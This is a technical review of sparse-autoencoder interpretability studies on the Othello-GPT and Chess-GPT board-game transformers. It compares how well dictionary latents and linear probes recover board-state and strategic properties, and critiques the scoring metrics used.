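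*Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* raises the concern that some latents describe the dictionary's training data more than the network. For Othello-GPT, a dictionary trained on championship games might have latents for popular openings that rarely occur in random play.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

| Test | If the penalty creates the combinations | If the network uses the combinations | If the dictionary is undertrained |
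|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more data | They remain | They remain | They change or disappear |
| Change the penalty | They change | The ones it uses remain | No clear prediction |
| Train on artificial activations with one direction per square | They still appear | They disappear | They appear only after short training |
| Compare them with the 1,036 legal-move patterns | They follow whatever is common | They follow the patterns | They follow neither reliably |

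The third test would be practical because Lee and colleagues built artificial activations of this kind from boards in real games to check their probes. An SAE trained on these activations could not copy combinations from a network. The last test is less decisive because patterns that make moves legal are also common in the games.

Some evidence about changing the penalty comes from language models. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty on latents that can be decomposed into others. In GPT-2 large, the resulting latents were active together less often and scored better on an automated interpretability test than those of a comparison SAE with the same number of active latents. The effect grew with the weight of the added penalty. The network had not changed, so at least some of the original combinations must have come from the way the SAE was trained.

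### Unfamiliar concepts or products of the loss

A network could have concepts that people don't recognise alongside ones they do. Othello-GPT has some familiar concepts, because probes can read the board state from its activations. It might also have concepts that are useful for predicting moves but have no name in any Othello book. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent may appear to respond to several unrelated things only because we describe them in human vocabulary. The positions that activate it could share a property that the network uses.

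If a network uses concepts that people don't, an SAE might find many real and interpretable concepts and still miss the ones a researcher cares about. But the sparsity penalty would also produce strange latents in a network that had only familiar concepts. A latent for "D4, E4 and F4 are mine, but G4 is yours" could be part of a calculation about legal moves, or it could just let the SAE reconstruct four squares with one latent instead of several. The positions that activate it most strongly would look the same in either case.

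A latent that matches no human concept is better evidence about the network if it reappears when the dictionary is retrained with different seeds and sparsity penalties. It should also be absent from a dictionary trained on a network with random weights, which has learned no concepts but whose activations still reflect patterns in the games. Most importantly, changing the network's activations along the latent's direction should change the predicted moves in the way the latent's description implies.

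SAEs may be useful for finding concepts that researchers can't already name, even if they are unreliable for those they can. Peng, Movva and colleagues first made this argument in 2025 (*Position*, 2026). They observe that SAEs had mostly given disappointing results on tasks where the researcher specifies a concept in advance. In one comparison on 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on a language model's activations. SAEs had done well when the task was to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

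Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't specify it beforehand, even if people already understand it. For example, a chess researcher knows what a pin is but may not know that a network's choice of move depends on one. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that SAEs have been improving at tasks with known concepts.

On this view, a researcher who wants to read D4 should train a probe, and a dictionary's lack of a D4 latent is weak evidence about its value for discovery. This is reasonable practical advice, but researchers can count what a dictionary missed only for concepts they already know. An early Othello dictionary had good single-latent detectors for only 9 of 180 board properties that probes could read. Researchers could see this gap because they had probes for those properties, and they would miss a similar gap for concepts that nobody has thought to probe.

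## Looking for the board in Othello-GPT's dictionaries

Robert Huben published the count of 9 out of 180 in the online newsletter *From AI to ZI* in March 2024. The count comes from comparing an SAE's latents with linear probes on the same network.

### Nine latents for 180 properties

Huben trained a new network with the same architecture as Othello-GPT, but on 640,000 random games instead of 20 million. Linear probes with mine/yours labels read its activations at layer 6 and got 10% of squares wrong. To put probes and latents on the same scale, Huben turned each probe's three scores into yes-or-no detectors. The detector for "mine", for example, is

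$$z_{\text{mine}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\text{yours}} + z_{\text{empty}}).$$

Of the 192 detectors, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 are for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start of every game.

The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in an activation. About 122 were active at a time, and the reconstruction did not explain 17% of the variance. Huben scored every latent as a detector for every property. Only nine latents had an AUROC above 0.9, and all nine distinguished an empty square from an occupied one. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, on a corner square, and the best one away from the corners scored 0.83.

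Empty squares and corner discs, which never flip, are the easiest to detect because the network only has to look for one move in the list. The SAE had no good latent for who owns a disc that can flip, which is the part of the board state that makes Othello-GPT interesting.

The 0.9 threshold is strict for latents that represent combinations. Suppose a latent is active only when D4 is mine, but only in a fraction $r$ of those positions. A random position where D4 is mine then outscores a random position where it isn't with probability $r$, and otherwise both score zero. If a tie counts as half,

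$$\text{AUROC} = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A latent for "D4 and E4 are both mine" with a recall of 0.5 would score 0.75, and it would need a recall of 0.8 to reach 0.9. Huben's count therefore measures how many properties closely match a single latent, not how much information about the board the dictionary lost.

Huben trained the SAE ten times with different initial weights and a different order of games. Good detectors kept appearing for the corners and the ring around the four central squares. A few corner latents could even tell mine from yours with an AUROC above 0.9. Players can reach the inner ring from the start of the game, and discs there affect many later moves, so Huben suspected that these squares are more prominent in the activations or the data, but did not test this.

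The latents' directions were closer to the probes' than one would expect from the count. Huben found the most similar latent for each of the 192 probe directions, and the matches were fairly close. Huben argued that a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a nearly perfect classifier. That is possible, but it depends on the rest of the latent's direction. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.6 to the probe has a perpendicular component of 0.8, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. If other squares affect the activation along that component, the latent will respond to them too.

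Huben found latents that were close to a probe direction but classified the square badly. One latent's activation strengths fell into two clear groups, but these did not match whether any particular square was mine, yours or empty. On the boards where it was strongest, the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. On another board, where the squares from E2 to E6 were all white instead, it was active but weaker. This looks like one of the combined latents that the sparsity penalty favours. Huben described it by colour, but "mine" or "yours" might fit better, because the network codes discs that way.

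Some latents also appeared to detect legal moves, which the network was trained to predict, but several of these turned out to detect empty squares. Such a latent scores fairly well as a detector of legal moves because a move can be legal only on an empty square. Huben had to test each hypothesis about a latent separately, with a program, and left the great majority of the 1,024 latents unexplained.

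### Was the dictionary or the network at fault?

Readers objected that Huben's network was much worse than the original. It made illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, and its representation of the board might not have been clear enough for an SAE to pick out. The probes could still read 90% of squares from the same activations, which partly answers the objection.

The SAE was also open to criticism. It was small, and it used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, with no constant vector $b_d$. One reader suspected that it needed 10 or 100 times as much data, because four passes through the training games had given clearly better results than one. Huben had not measured loss recovered, so nobody knew how well the network could play from the reconstructions. The 17% of the variance missing from the reconstructions might have included much of the information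 about who owns which disc.

Another reader worried that 122 active latents were too many to be interpretable. Huben had accepted this number because single-square latents alone would account for 64, so a much sparser SAE would have ruled out the result the test was designed to detect.

Huben then tried earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights, which raised the count from 9 to 33 of the 180 properties, or 18%. The separate weights helped only a little, mostly in layers 2 to 4, which already had the most detectors. One run on layer 3 found up to 30 detectors, all for squares in the inner ring or on the edge of the board except for one in the ring between. The choice of layer explains part of the low count, but most of the properties still had no detector.

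The objection about illegal moves became much weaker when another group reported training SAEs on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT, with various sizes and sparsity penalties, and getting results it called extremely similar. The group gave no figures and, after reading Huben's report, saw little reason to write up the work. Another researcher who used the original network also rarely found latents for single squares in later layers. These latents were more common in the middle layers, while the later layers tended to have latents for several neighbouring squares.

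This researcher's SAEs had at most 1,024 latents, so a larger dictionary might have done better. Karvonen and colleagues later trained SAEs with four and eight times as many latents, and Cao and colleagues studied the original network after layer 5.

The most basic objection was that nobody should have expected latents for single squares, since the network may compute with other units. Huben replied that the experiment was meant to show that an SAE can find understandable latents and still miss concepts that probes can detect.

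One example is enough to show that this can happen, so most of the technical criticism does not undermine Huben's main point. We can't conclude much more from the count of 9, because it depends on the layer, the SAE design and a threshold that Huben called semi-arbitrary, and the revised count is already more than three times as high.

### All four kinds of latent, but how many of each?

A month before Huben's report, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) found in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionaries recover every type of feature that earlier probing work had found in Othello networks. This is compatible with Huben's seemingly opposite result, because a type counts as found if even one latent represents one square, whereas Huben counted how many squares had a latent.

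They trained a smaller network, with six layers and 128 numbers per activation, and gave it separate dictionaries for the output of each attention step and each MLP. Because these outputs add up to the residual stream, one can calculate how much a latent in an early layer contributes to a later one. Each dictionary had 1,024 latents, and He and colleagues describe four kinds:

| What the latent represents | Where they found it |
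|---|---|
| The latest move, sometimes with the direction of a flip | mainly the first layer, also the MLPs of the next three |
| A square holds my disc or yours | second to fifth layers |
| A square is empty | attention step of the last layer |
| A move is legal | MLP of the last layer |

To identify a latent, they ran the network on 1.2 million boards and kept the 2,048 on which the latent was strongest. A program then summarised these boards, showing, for instance, where the latest move was, which moves were legal and what each square usually contained. They wrote the program because they had found it difficult to compare 64 boards by eye and tended to see false patterns. For one latent, the latest move was on the same square in all 2,048 boards, so they named the latent after that move.

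This is much better than a visual check, but it covers only the strongest activations. A given square is the latest move in roughly one position out of 60, or about 20,000 of the 1.2 million boards, so the check looked at about a tenth of the cases the name covers. He and colleagues don't report precision or recall, or how many of the 64 squares have their own latent.

The dictionaries' sparsity penalty was also probably too weak, as the paper acknowledges. This led to almost perfect reconstruction but left about 75% of latents dead. About 1,000 latents were active for each position across all 12 dictionaries. If a quarter of the latents in each dictionary were alive, about a third of the roughly 3,000 live latents were active at once. A sparser dictionary might have merged some of the single-square latents into combinations.

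### Tracing one latent back to others

He and colleagues mainly wanted to find circuits, the chains of latents through which a network computes something. Researchers usually look for circuits by changing one part of a network at a time and measuring the effect, but this takes many runs and can push the network into states it never normally reaches. He and colleagues instead calculated contributions from a single ordinary run.

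The calculation is simple for attention if one treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. The output is then a weighted sum of earlier latents. An MLP is harder because its neurons are non-linear. For a later latent with encoder row $e$, the paper defines the approximate direct contribution of an earlier latent with strength $c_k$ and direction $d_k$ as

$$e \cdot W_{\text{out}}\big[(W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x)\big].$$

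Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's weights, $x$ is its full input, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With ReLU neurons, $\sigma$ is 1 for each active neuron and 0 for each inactive one. The formula holds these entries fixed at their values from the actual run.

Suppose one latent adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The total is 2, so the neuron is on, and the method assigns the latents contributions of 3 and −1, each multiplied by the neuron's effect on the later latent. If the second latent subtracts 4 instead, the neuron is off and both contributions are zero. This hides the second latent's role in keeping the neuron off, which matters if the neuron would have suppressed the later latent. He et al. acknowledge this weakness.

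They compared the method with directly removing latents, using the three strongest latents in each of the six MLPs on ten games. They used each method to list the five most important contributors to each of these 180 latents. The number of contributors on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.68. Two lists of five that share four entries would score 0.67, so the methods agree well, though on a small sample.

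One circuit detects a flip. Three latents in the first layer's attention step represent three moves along a line, with discs in the pattern white, black, white. The second layer's MLP combines them into a latent indicating that the middle disc has become "mine".

Another circuit carries information about the board forward from earlier moves. The network copied discs from the player's previous turn through one attention head, because discs labelled "mine" on that turn keep the same label now. It used a different head for the opponent's turn, where the labels have to be swapped. The latent that He and colleagues traced in this example represents a combination of six squares, so such combinations appear even in dictionaries that also have single-square latents. Its three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of its strength, although most of the others had nearly the same meaning.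 The paper presents these as cases from particular games, not as a general account of how the network plays.

### A claim that SAEs beat probes

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) view SAEs more favourably than Huben does. They claim that SAEs give more distinctive and disentangled features, while linear probes mainly pick up whatever helps classification. They trained an eight-layer network on random Othello games and drew separate board maps for the SAEs and the probes. The SAE maps show clear patterns, such as corners and edges in layer 1, while the probe maps look scattered.

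But the two sets of maps measure different things:

| | SAE maps | Probe maps |
|---|---|---|
| What they count for each square | latents | MLP neurons |
| What qualifies | among the top 50 latents with an AUROC above 0.7 | cosine above 0.2 with a probe direction |
| Properties | empty, mine and yours | mine only |

The probe maps show how many individual neurons point roughly the same way as a probe, not how well the probe reads each square. A square would look blank on the map if the probe read it accurately from many neurons that each contribute a little. A fair comparison would map the AUROC of the probe and of the best latent for every square. Huben did essentially this and got the opposite result. The SAE maps also use a low threshold. By the formula above, a latent that never fires wrongly needs a recall of only 0.4 to score 0.7.

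Du and colleagues also report latents for stability, a concept from Othello strategy. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They labelled 104,000 boards with a program that marks a disc as stable if it is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior with eight stable neighbours. They looked for latents that predict these labels with an AUROC above 0.8, and found most of them in layers 2 to 4.

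As written in the paper, the rule ignores colour, so it marks some discs as stable when they aren't. Suppose White has a disc on the corner A1 and Black has one next to it on B1. The rule marks B1 as stable, but if White plays C1, the black disc flips.

The labels also make it hard to tell stability from simpler properties. A corner counts as stable as soon as it is occupied, so a latent for "this corner is occupied" would predict its stability perfectly. The highest AUROCs in layer 2, about 0.95, are for corners. One of these latents also scores well on the squares along the adjacent edge, with its AUROC falling steadily from 0.95 at the corner to 0.85 five squares away. A latent that only detects whether the corner is occupied would produce the same pattern, because the rule makes an edge disc stable only if an unbroken row of discs connects it to a corner.

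Another latent, in layer 4, scores above 0.8 on 26 squares. It could be a general signal for stability, but stable discs accumulate as the board fills up, so a latent that tracked the stage of the game might also score well. A baseline that used only the move number would help distinguish these two explanations.

The stability result can't show that SAEs outperform probes, because the method section describes probes only for empty, mine and yours. A stability probe would have been easy to train, since labels were available for every board. Without one, the lack of good stability latents in layers 5 to 8 doesn't show that information about stability is missing from those layers.

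Du and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They trained the stability SAEs with two seeds and found that the results varied. They also suggest that the latents may represent corner or edge patterns that together resemble stability. This seems more likely than the latents representing stability itself, because the network learned from random games.

### Describing every latent on a smaller board

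In the UCLA master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) starts from the latents and asks how many have a simple description. A dictionary could do very well on this test and badly on Huben's if, for example, every latent represented a clear combination of squares and none represented a single square.

The network plays Othello on a 6×6 board and has six layers with 128 numbers per activation. Zhang trained it on about 5.7 million random games. Of its top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves in the position, 99.62% are legal. Linear probes read the board with up to 98.0% accuracy using mine/yours labels, compared with 75.5% using black/white. Mine/yours labels also work better on the full-sized board.

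Each layer had a JumpReLU SAE for its residual stream and a JumpReLU transcoder for its MLP, both with 8,192 latents. With any one of these 12 dictionaries in place, the network's accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%. The dictionaries therefore keep what the network needs to find legal moves, a question Huben's test left open.

They do so partly because Zhang trained them to. The loss was the network's prediction error plus a penalty on the number of active latents, with no term for reconstructing the activation. Zhang concludes that if a latent has no clear description, the cause must be the network's representations and not poor training. That conclusion is too strong, because a dictionary can preserve the predictions while changing the activation considerably, and different dictionaries might preserve the predictions equally well.

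Zhang described the latents with decision trees, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* had done for neurons. The trees could split on about 700 yes-or-no facts, including the contents of each square, recent moves, flips and the number of legal moves. The table shows how many latents had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99.

| Layer | Transcoder latents tested | F1 above 0.99 | SAE latents tested | F1 above 0.99 |
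|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 150 (58.1%) | 617 | 221 (35.8%) |
| 2 | 444 | 74 (16.7%) | 714 | 201 (28.2%) |
| 3 | 647 | 67 (10.4%) | 663 | 137 (20.7%) |
| 4 | 896 | 44 (4.9%) | 351 | 54 (15.4%) |
| 5 | 542 | 22 (4.1%) | 460 | 47 (10.2%) |
| 6 | 2,938 | 53 (1.8%) | 4,108 | 280 (6.8%) |
| All | 5,725 | 410 (7.2%) | 6,913 | 940 (13.6%) |

Most of the trees that passed were at most four questions deep, so about 7% of transcoder latents and 14% of SAE latents have a description that most people would call simple and accurate. Zhang excluded latents that were active too rarely to test, which made up more than a fifth of the live latents of each type.

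With a cutoff of 0.9, the shares rise to 67% for transcoders and 50% for SAEs. But these trees can apply up to ten tests in a row, and Zhang says that most of the trees in the last layer are too complicated for people to understand. The thesis also classes about 70% of latents of both types as "simple" because a single tree and a group of 100 trees both score above 0.9. The SAE figure contradicts the thesis's table, in which only half of SAE latents have a single tree that scores above 0.9.

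Even the scores near 0.99 may overstate how accurate the descriptions are. Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with the latent on and off, although most latents are usually off. If a latent is active in 1% of positions and its tree is right 99% of the time in both groups, its F1 score is 0.99 on a balanced sample. In ordinary games the score would fall to about 0.66, because errors among the many inactive positions would produce as many false alarms as correct detections. If Zhang's validation samples were also balanced, rare latents could score considerably lower in ordinary games.

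Many of the simplest descriptions are of the form "nobody has yet played on this square", which for any square outside the centre means that it is empty. Huben's nine latents represented the same thing. In the fourth layer, Zhang found such latents much easier to understand than the others.

Some latents correspond to a disc's owner. One in the fifth layer's transcoder is active when a particular square holds the opponent's disc, and a decision tree with a single question describes it with an F1 score of 0.96. Zhang calls this a rare case, since the trees for 74% of the interpretable latents in that transcoder need between five and ten questions. Other latents are active in broader situations, such as when at least 28 discs are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal.

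Zhang suggests that explaining more latents would take better descriptions rather than bigger trees. Groups of 100 trees succeeded on only 13% of transcoder latents and 8% of SAE latents that single trees had failed to describe well, while both methods failed on 13% and 20%, respectively. These percentages come from the same comparison as the doubtful 70% figure, so they are rough at best.

Zhang also edited some latents during one 32-move game to see whether the predictions would change. Nine latents in the fifth layer's transcoder had descriptions involving the opponent's disc on one square. Switching off all nine raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%, while switching off three of them raised it to 5.6%. The network's information about a single square was therefore spread over several latents, at least in this position.

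## Scoring probes and dictionaries on the same chess and Othello positions

A dictionary can spread its information about one square over several latents, so its score depends on how many latents a researcher combines. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave each dictionary two scores, one for its best single latents and one for all its precise latents together. They also scored linear probes on the same activations. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each model, Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT, on the residual stream after the sixth layer. The SAEs were standard or Gated, with or without p-annealing.

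### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores first turn each latent into a yes-or-no detector. If $f_i^{\max}$ is the greatest strength that latent $i$ reaches in a large sample, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $t$ is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A higher threshold usually gives better precision and worse recall. Suppose my knight is on f3 in 100 positions. A latent is active in 120 positions, 90 of them with the knight there, so its precision is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.82. Above a fifth of its maximum strength, it is active in only 84 positions, and 80 of those are correct. Its precision is now 0.95 and its F1 score is 0.87.

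Coverage takes the best latent for each property $g$ in a list $\mathcal{G}$ and averages the F1 scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Board reconstruction has two steps. On a first set of games, the researchers find every latent that indicates $g$ with a precision of at least 0.95. On a second set, they predict that $g$ is true whenever at least one of those latents is active. This gives a predicted board $P_t(x)$ for each test position, and the score is the average agreement with the true board $b(x)$ over the test positions $D$:

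$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t}\, F_1(P_t(x);\, b(x)).$$

Taken literally, the first formula picks the best threshold for each property, and the second picks the best one for each test position, which requires knowing the answer. The paper's text instead describes a single sweep that keeps the threshold with the best coverage, usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Cao and colleagues also use one threshold for all properties when they calculate coverage.

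Coverage and reconstruction can differ a lot for the same dictionary. Suppose two latents each fire on a different half of the 100 positions with my knight on f3, and on no other positions. Coverage is only 0.67, the F1 score of either latent alone, but reconstruction is 1.0 because together they identify all 100.

A latent can also have excellent coverage but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. For example, a latent that is active in all 100 positions where the property holds and in 10 others has an F1 score of 0.95, but its precision of 0.91 is too low for it to be used in the reconstruction.

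Pooling latents can also add errors. Suppose ten latents are each active in the same 95 positions with the knight and in 5 positions without it, and no two latents share a false positive. Each latent has a precision of 0.95. Pooled, they predict the knight correctly in 95 positions and incorrectly in 50, so precision falls to 0.66. Having many latents that barely pass the rule therefore doesn't guarantee a high reconstruction score.

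Karvonen and colleagues read the activations only just before White's move, at the full stop after the move number in chess, so "mine" always means White. In scoring, they ignored empty squares. In chess, they also ignored pieces on their starting squares, because early in a game the move number is enough to predict them. An SAE trained after the first layer, where probes find very little about the board, scores 0.01 for reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 when those pieces are counted.

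### How well each method reads the board

The table gives the best scores for the piece-on-square and disc-on-square properties. As a baseline, Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on networks with random weights.

| Score | SAE, untrained network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
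| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Single latents are poor detectors of single squares in both games, but groups of latents do much better. A latent that never fires wrongly needs a recall of only 0.32 to score 0.48. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents may represent combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, which would produce this pattern. The low scores for untrained networks show that most of the dictionaries' performance comes from what the networks learned.

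The probes do better on both measures, and the researchers suggest that the SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations. This is plausible for chess, where the best reconstruction score is 0.13 below the probe's. In Othello the gap is only 0.04, and the rule for reading the latents could account for some of it. The researchers note that a different rule might give qualitatively different results. Training a new probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations would help test this. If it predicted the board state as well as a probe on the original activations, the SAE would have preserved the information, and the loss would come from the precision rule.

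The paper gives two different sets of SAE scores for chess. Its appendix lists the best scores for the same board properties as 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, not 0.48 and 0.85. The scores for the probe (0.98) and the untrained network (0.11 and 0.01) are the same in both places. The paper does not explain the difference, but the appendix may use a smaller set of SAEs or an earlier run. The ranking is the same either way, but the SAEs trail the probe in reconstruction by 0.13 in one table and 0.31 in the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

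The Othello coverage may have a different problem. Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation code and report that it ignores the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so the highest possible coverage is 128/192, or 0.667. They left their own figures uncorrected to keep them comparable with the earlier ones, which suggests that the 0.52 in the table has the same ceiling. If so, the average over the other 128 properties is 0.78.

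The untrained network provides a rough check. About 47% of squares are empty in an average Othello position, so a given square holds my disc in roughly 26.5% of positions. A latent that was always active would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.265 and an F1 score of 0.42. Two thirds of that is 0.28, close to the 0.27 in the table. This is consistent with the published figure being a third too low, but it could be a coincidence, since the dictionary may not contain such a latent.

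The same ceiling can't apply to the probe, whose coverage is 0.99, so the table probably exaggerates the difference between probes and single latents in Othello. A corrected figure of 0.78 would still be consistent with Huben's count of 9 out of 180, because a latent that scores 0.78 and is never wrong when it fires has a recall of 0.64. That gives an AUROC of 0.82, below Huben's cutoff of 0.9.

Coverage in chess could have a similar but less restrictive limit. Of the 768 chess properties, 32 place a pawn on the first or last rank, where pawns can never stand. If the average counts these as zeros, coverage cannot exceed 0.96. Coverage also weights all properties equally, so a white king on h8 counts as much as a white knight on f3, although a dictionary has far fewer chances to learn the former.

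### Strategic properties and the text of the moves

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves. They left these out for Othello because Othello-GPT learned from random moves. Each cell below gives the score on Chess-GPT, then the score on the same network with random weights.

| Property of the player to move | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage |
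|---|---|---|---|
| is in check | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 |
| can give check | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| can capture the queen | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.09 |
| has a queen | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| has both bishops | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| may still castle | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| has a fork | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.07 |
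| has a pin on the board | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| can capture en passant | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.06 |
| has an ambiguous move | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| faces a threat on a given square | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| can move to a given square | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.45 |
| piece on a given square | 0.98 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.11 |

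(An ambiguous move is one where two pieces of the same type can reach the same square, so the written move has to specify which of them moves.)

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the network has learned chess. An SAE on the untrained network detects whether a player has a queen almost as well as one on the trained network, with reconstruction scores of 0.95 for the untrained network and 0.97 for the trained one. Most players keep their queen for much of the game, so the move number is a good predictor of whether they still have it. Simple cues also help predict castling rights, because castling has its own notation in the move text and players tend to lose the right to castle as the game goes on. The score for castling rights is 0.75 on an untrained network, compared with 0.98 on the trained one.

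Comparing with an untrained network doesn't reveal every shortcut, though. Being in check gets a perfect score on the trained network and almost nothing on the untrained one. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", and the activation comes from just a few characters later, so Chess-GPT could get its perfect score by storing whether there was a plus sign rather than computing check from the board. An untrained network mixes that character with everything else in the text and makes no special use of it. A simple classifier on the last few characters would be a better baseline here, just as disc placement is a better baseline than random weights for an Othello probe.

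The en passant result is more impressive, because the untrained network scores near zero on all three measures, while Chess-GPT's best single latent scores 0.90. A pawn can capture en passant only immediately after an opposing pawn has moved two squares and landed beside it. The text gives the last move, but detecting the opportunity also requires knowing where the player's own pawns are and where the opposing pawn came from. Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts such as this one, but this dictionary evidently has a latent dedicated to it.

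The coverage scores for three other properties are much less impressive than they look. If a property is true in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 score of

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With $p = 0.35$, that is 0.52, which matches the untrained network's coverage score for "can give check". The best latent in the trained network scores 0.54. So a dictionary may have no useful latent for this property despite a moderate coverage score, and the reconstruction score of 0.27 also suggests this. The linear probe scores 0.93, against 0.19 on the untrained network, so the activations contain the information along a single direction. Coverage scores for ambiguous moves and pins are also only slightly higher than in the untrained network (0.57 against 0.52 for ambiguous moves, and 0.33 against 0.25 for pins).

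Forks and pins are hard for both methods. The probe scores 0.68 for forks, while the SAEs score 0.13 for reconstruction and 0.38 for coverage. Reconstruction is lower than coverage because few latents, if any, indicate a fork with 95% precision. For pins, the researchers show a latent that responds to moves answering a diagonal check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board. It is precise but misses pins that arise in other ways, which fits the low reconstruction score of 0.20.

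Probes score below 0.95 on six of the fifteen rows in the paper's full table. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Chess-GPT does not represent these properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all. The probes' threshold may also contribute to the low scores. On the untrained network, probes for pins score zero, although a detector that always predicted a pin would score higher. A probe trained to minimise errors on a rare property tends to predict that the property is absent too often, and the paper describes a search over thresholds only for the latents. The same search might raise the probes' scores for forks and pins.

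### Is one latent a fair rival for a probe?

A probe has a different advantage on the other properties, because training fits its 512 weights to each label, while coverage is limited to selecting among existing latents. The probe should therefore score higher even if every latent were meaningful.

Coverage still relies heavily on labels. With 8,192 latents and ten thresholds, it tests 81,920 detectors for each property and keeps the best. Board reconstruction also uses labels, to test the precision of every latent for every property. The comparison is therefore between fitting a direction to the labels and using the same labels to search a fixed set of directions. The dictionary's score measures how well its latents match the researcher's list of properties, while the probe's score indicates how much of that list a linear readout could recover. Neither score measures how well a method discovers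 properties that aren't on the list.

Between these extremes, a researcher can let a probe read a small number of latents, a method called sparse probing. The researcher picks a set $S$ of $k$ latents, usually those that differ most between positions with the property and positions without it, and trains a classifier on their strengths:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(x)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With $k = 1$, this is close to coverage. With larger values of $k$, it can combine latents in ways that board reconstruction cannot, because the weights may be negative.

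Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "D4 is occupied" and another for "D4 is yours", both with a strength of 1 when active, but none for "D4 is mine". D4 is mine in only half the positions where the first latent is active and in none where the second is, so neither latent passes the precision rule and the reconstruction of "D4 is mine" fails. Coverage is 0.67, from the first latent alone. But subtracting the second latent's strength from the first's gives 1 when the disc is mine and 0 otherwise, so a sparse probe with two latents classifies every position correctly.

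The value of $k$ at which the score stops rising would show whether a dictionary spreads a concept over two latents or fifty, which neither board score measures. A probe on all 8,192 latents would have 16 times as many weights as an ordinary probe, so a high score would no longer show that the dictionary had isolated the concept.

Sparse probing results in language models depend strongly on the task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), scores range from 0.944 to 0.978 on one news-classification task and from 0.551 to 0.856 on a task from the GLUE benchmark. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 tasks that found no overall advantage for latents.

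### The same scores for newer designs

If the main weakness of dictionaries is that they merge or split concepts, a design that reduces this should improve coverage. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together, seemed a good candidate. Bussmann and colleagues tested how well latents detect the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma 2 2B. With about 40 latents active at a time, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK SAEs spread the same information over three.

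On Chess-GPT, however, Matryoshka SAEs had about the same coverage and board reconstruction as standard, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs when L0 was at most 150, the range where every design tended to score best. With more active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the others. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is because Chess-GPT's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents are already a large fraction of that number.

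They regard large language models as the more relevant test. The chess result is still informative, because Matryoshka SAEs should help most when some concepts are more general than others, as "punctuation mark" is more general than "comma". The piece-on-square properties are all equally specific, so a small first group of latents has no natural set of general concepts to learn. Fixing the combined latents that lower coverage in board games may require a different method.

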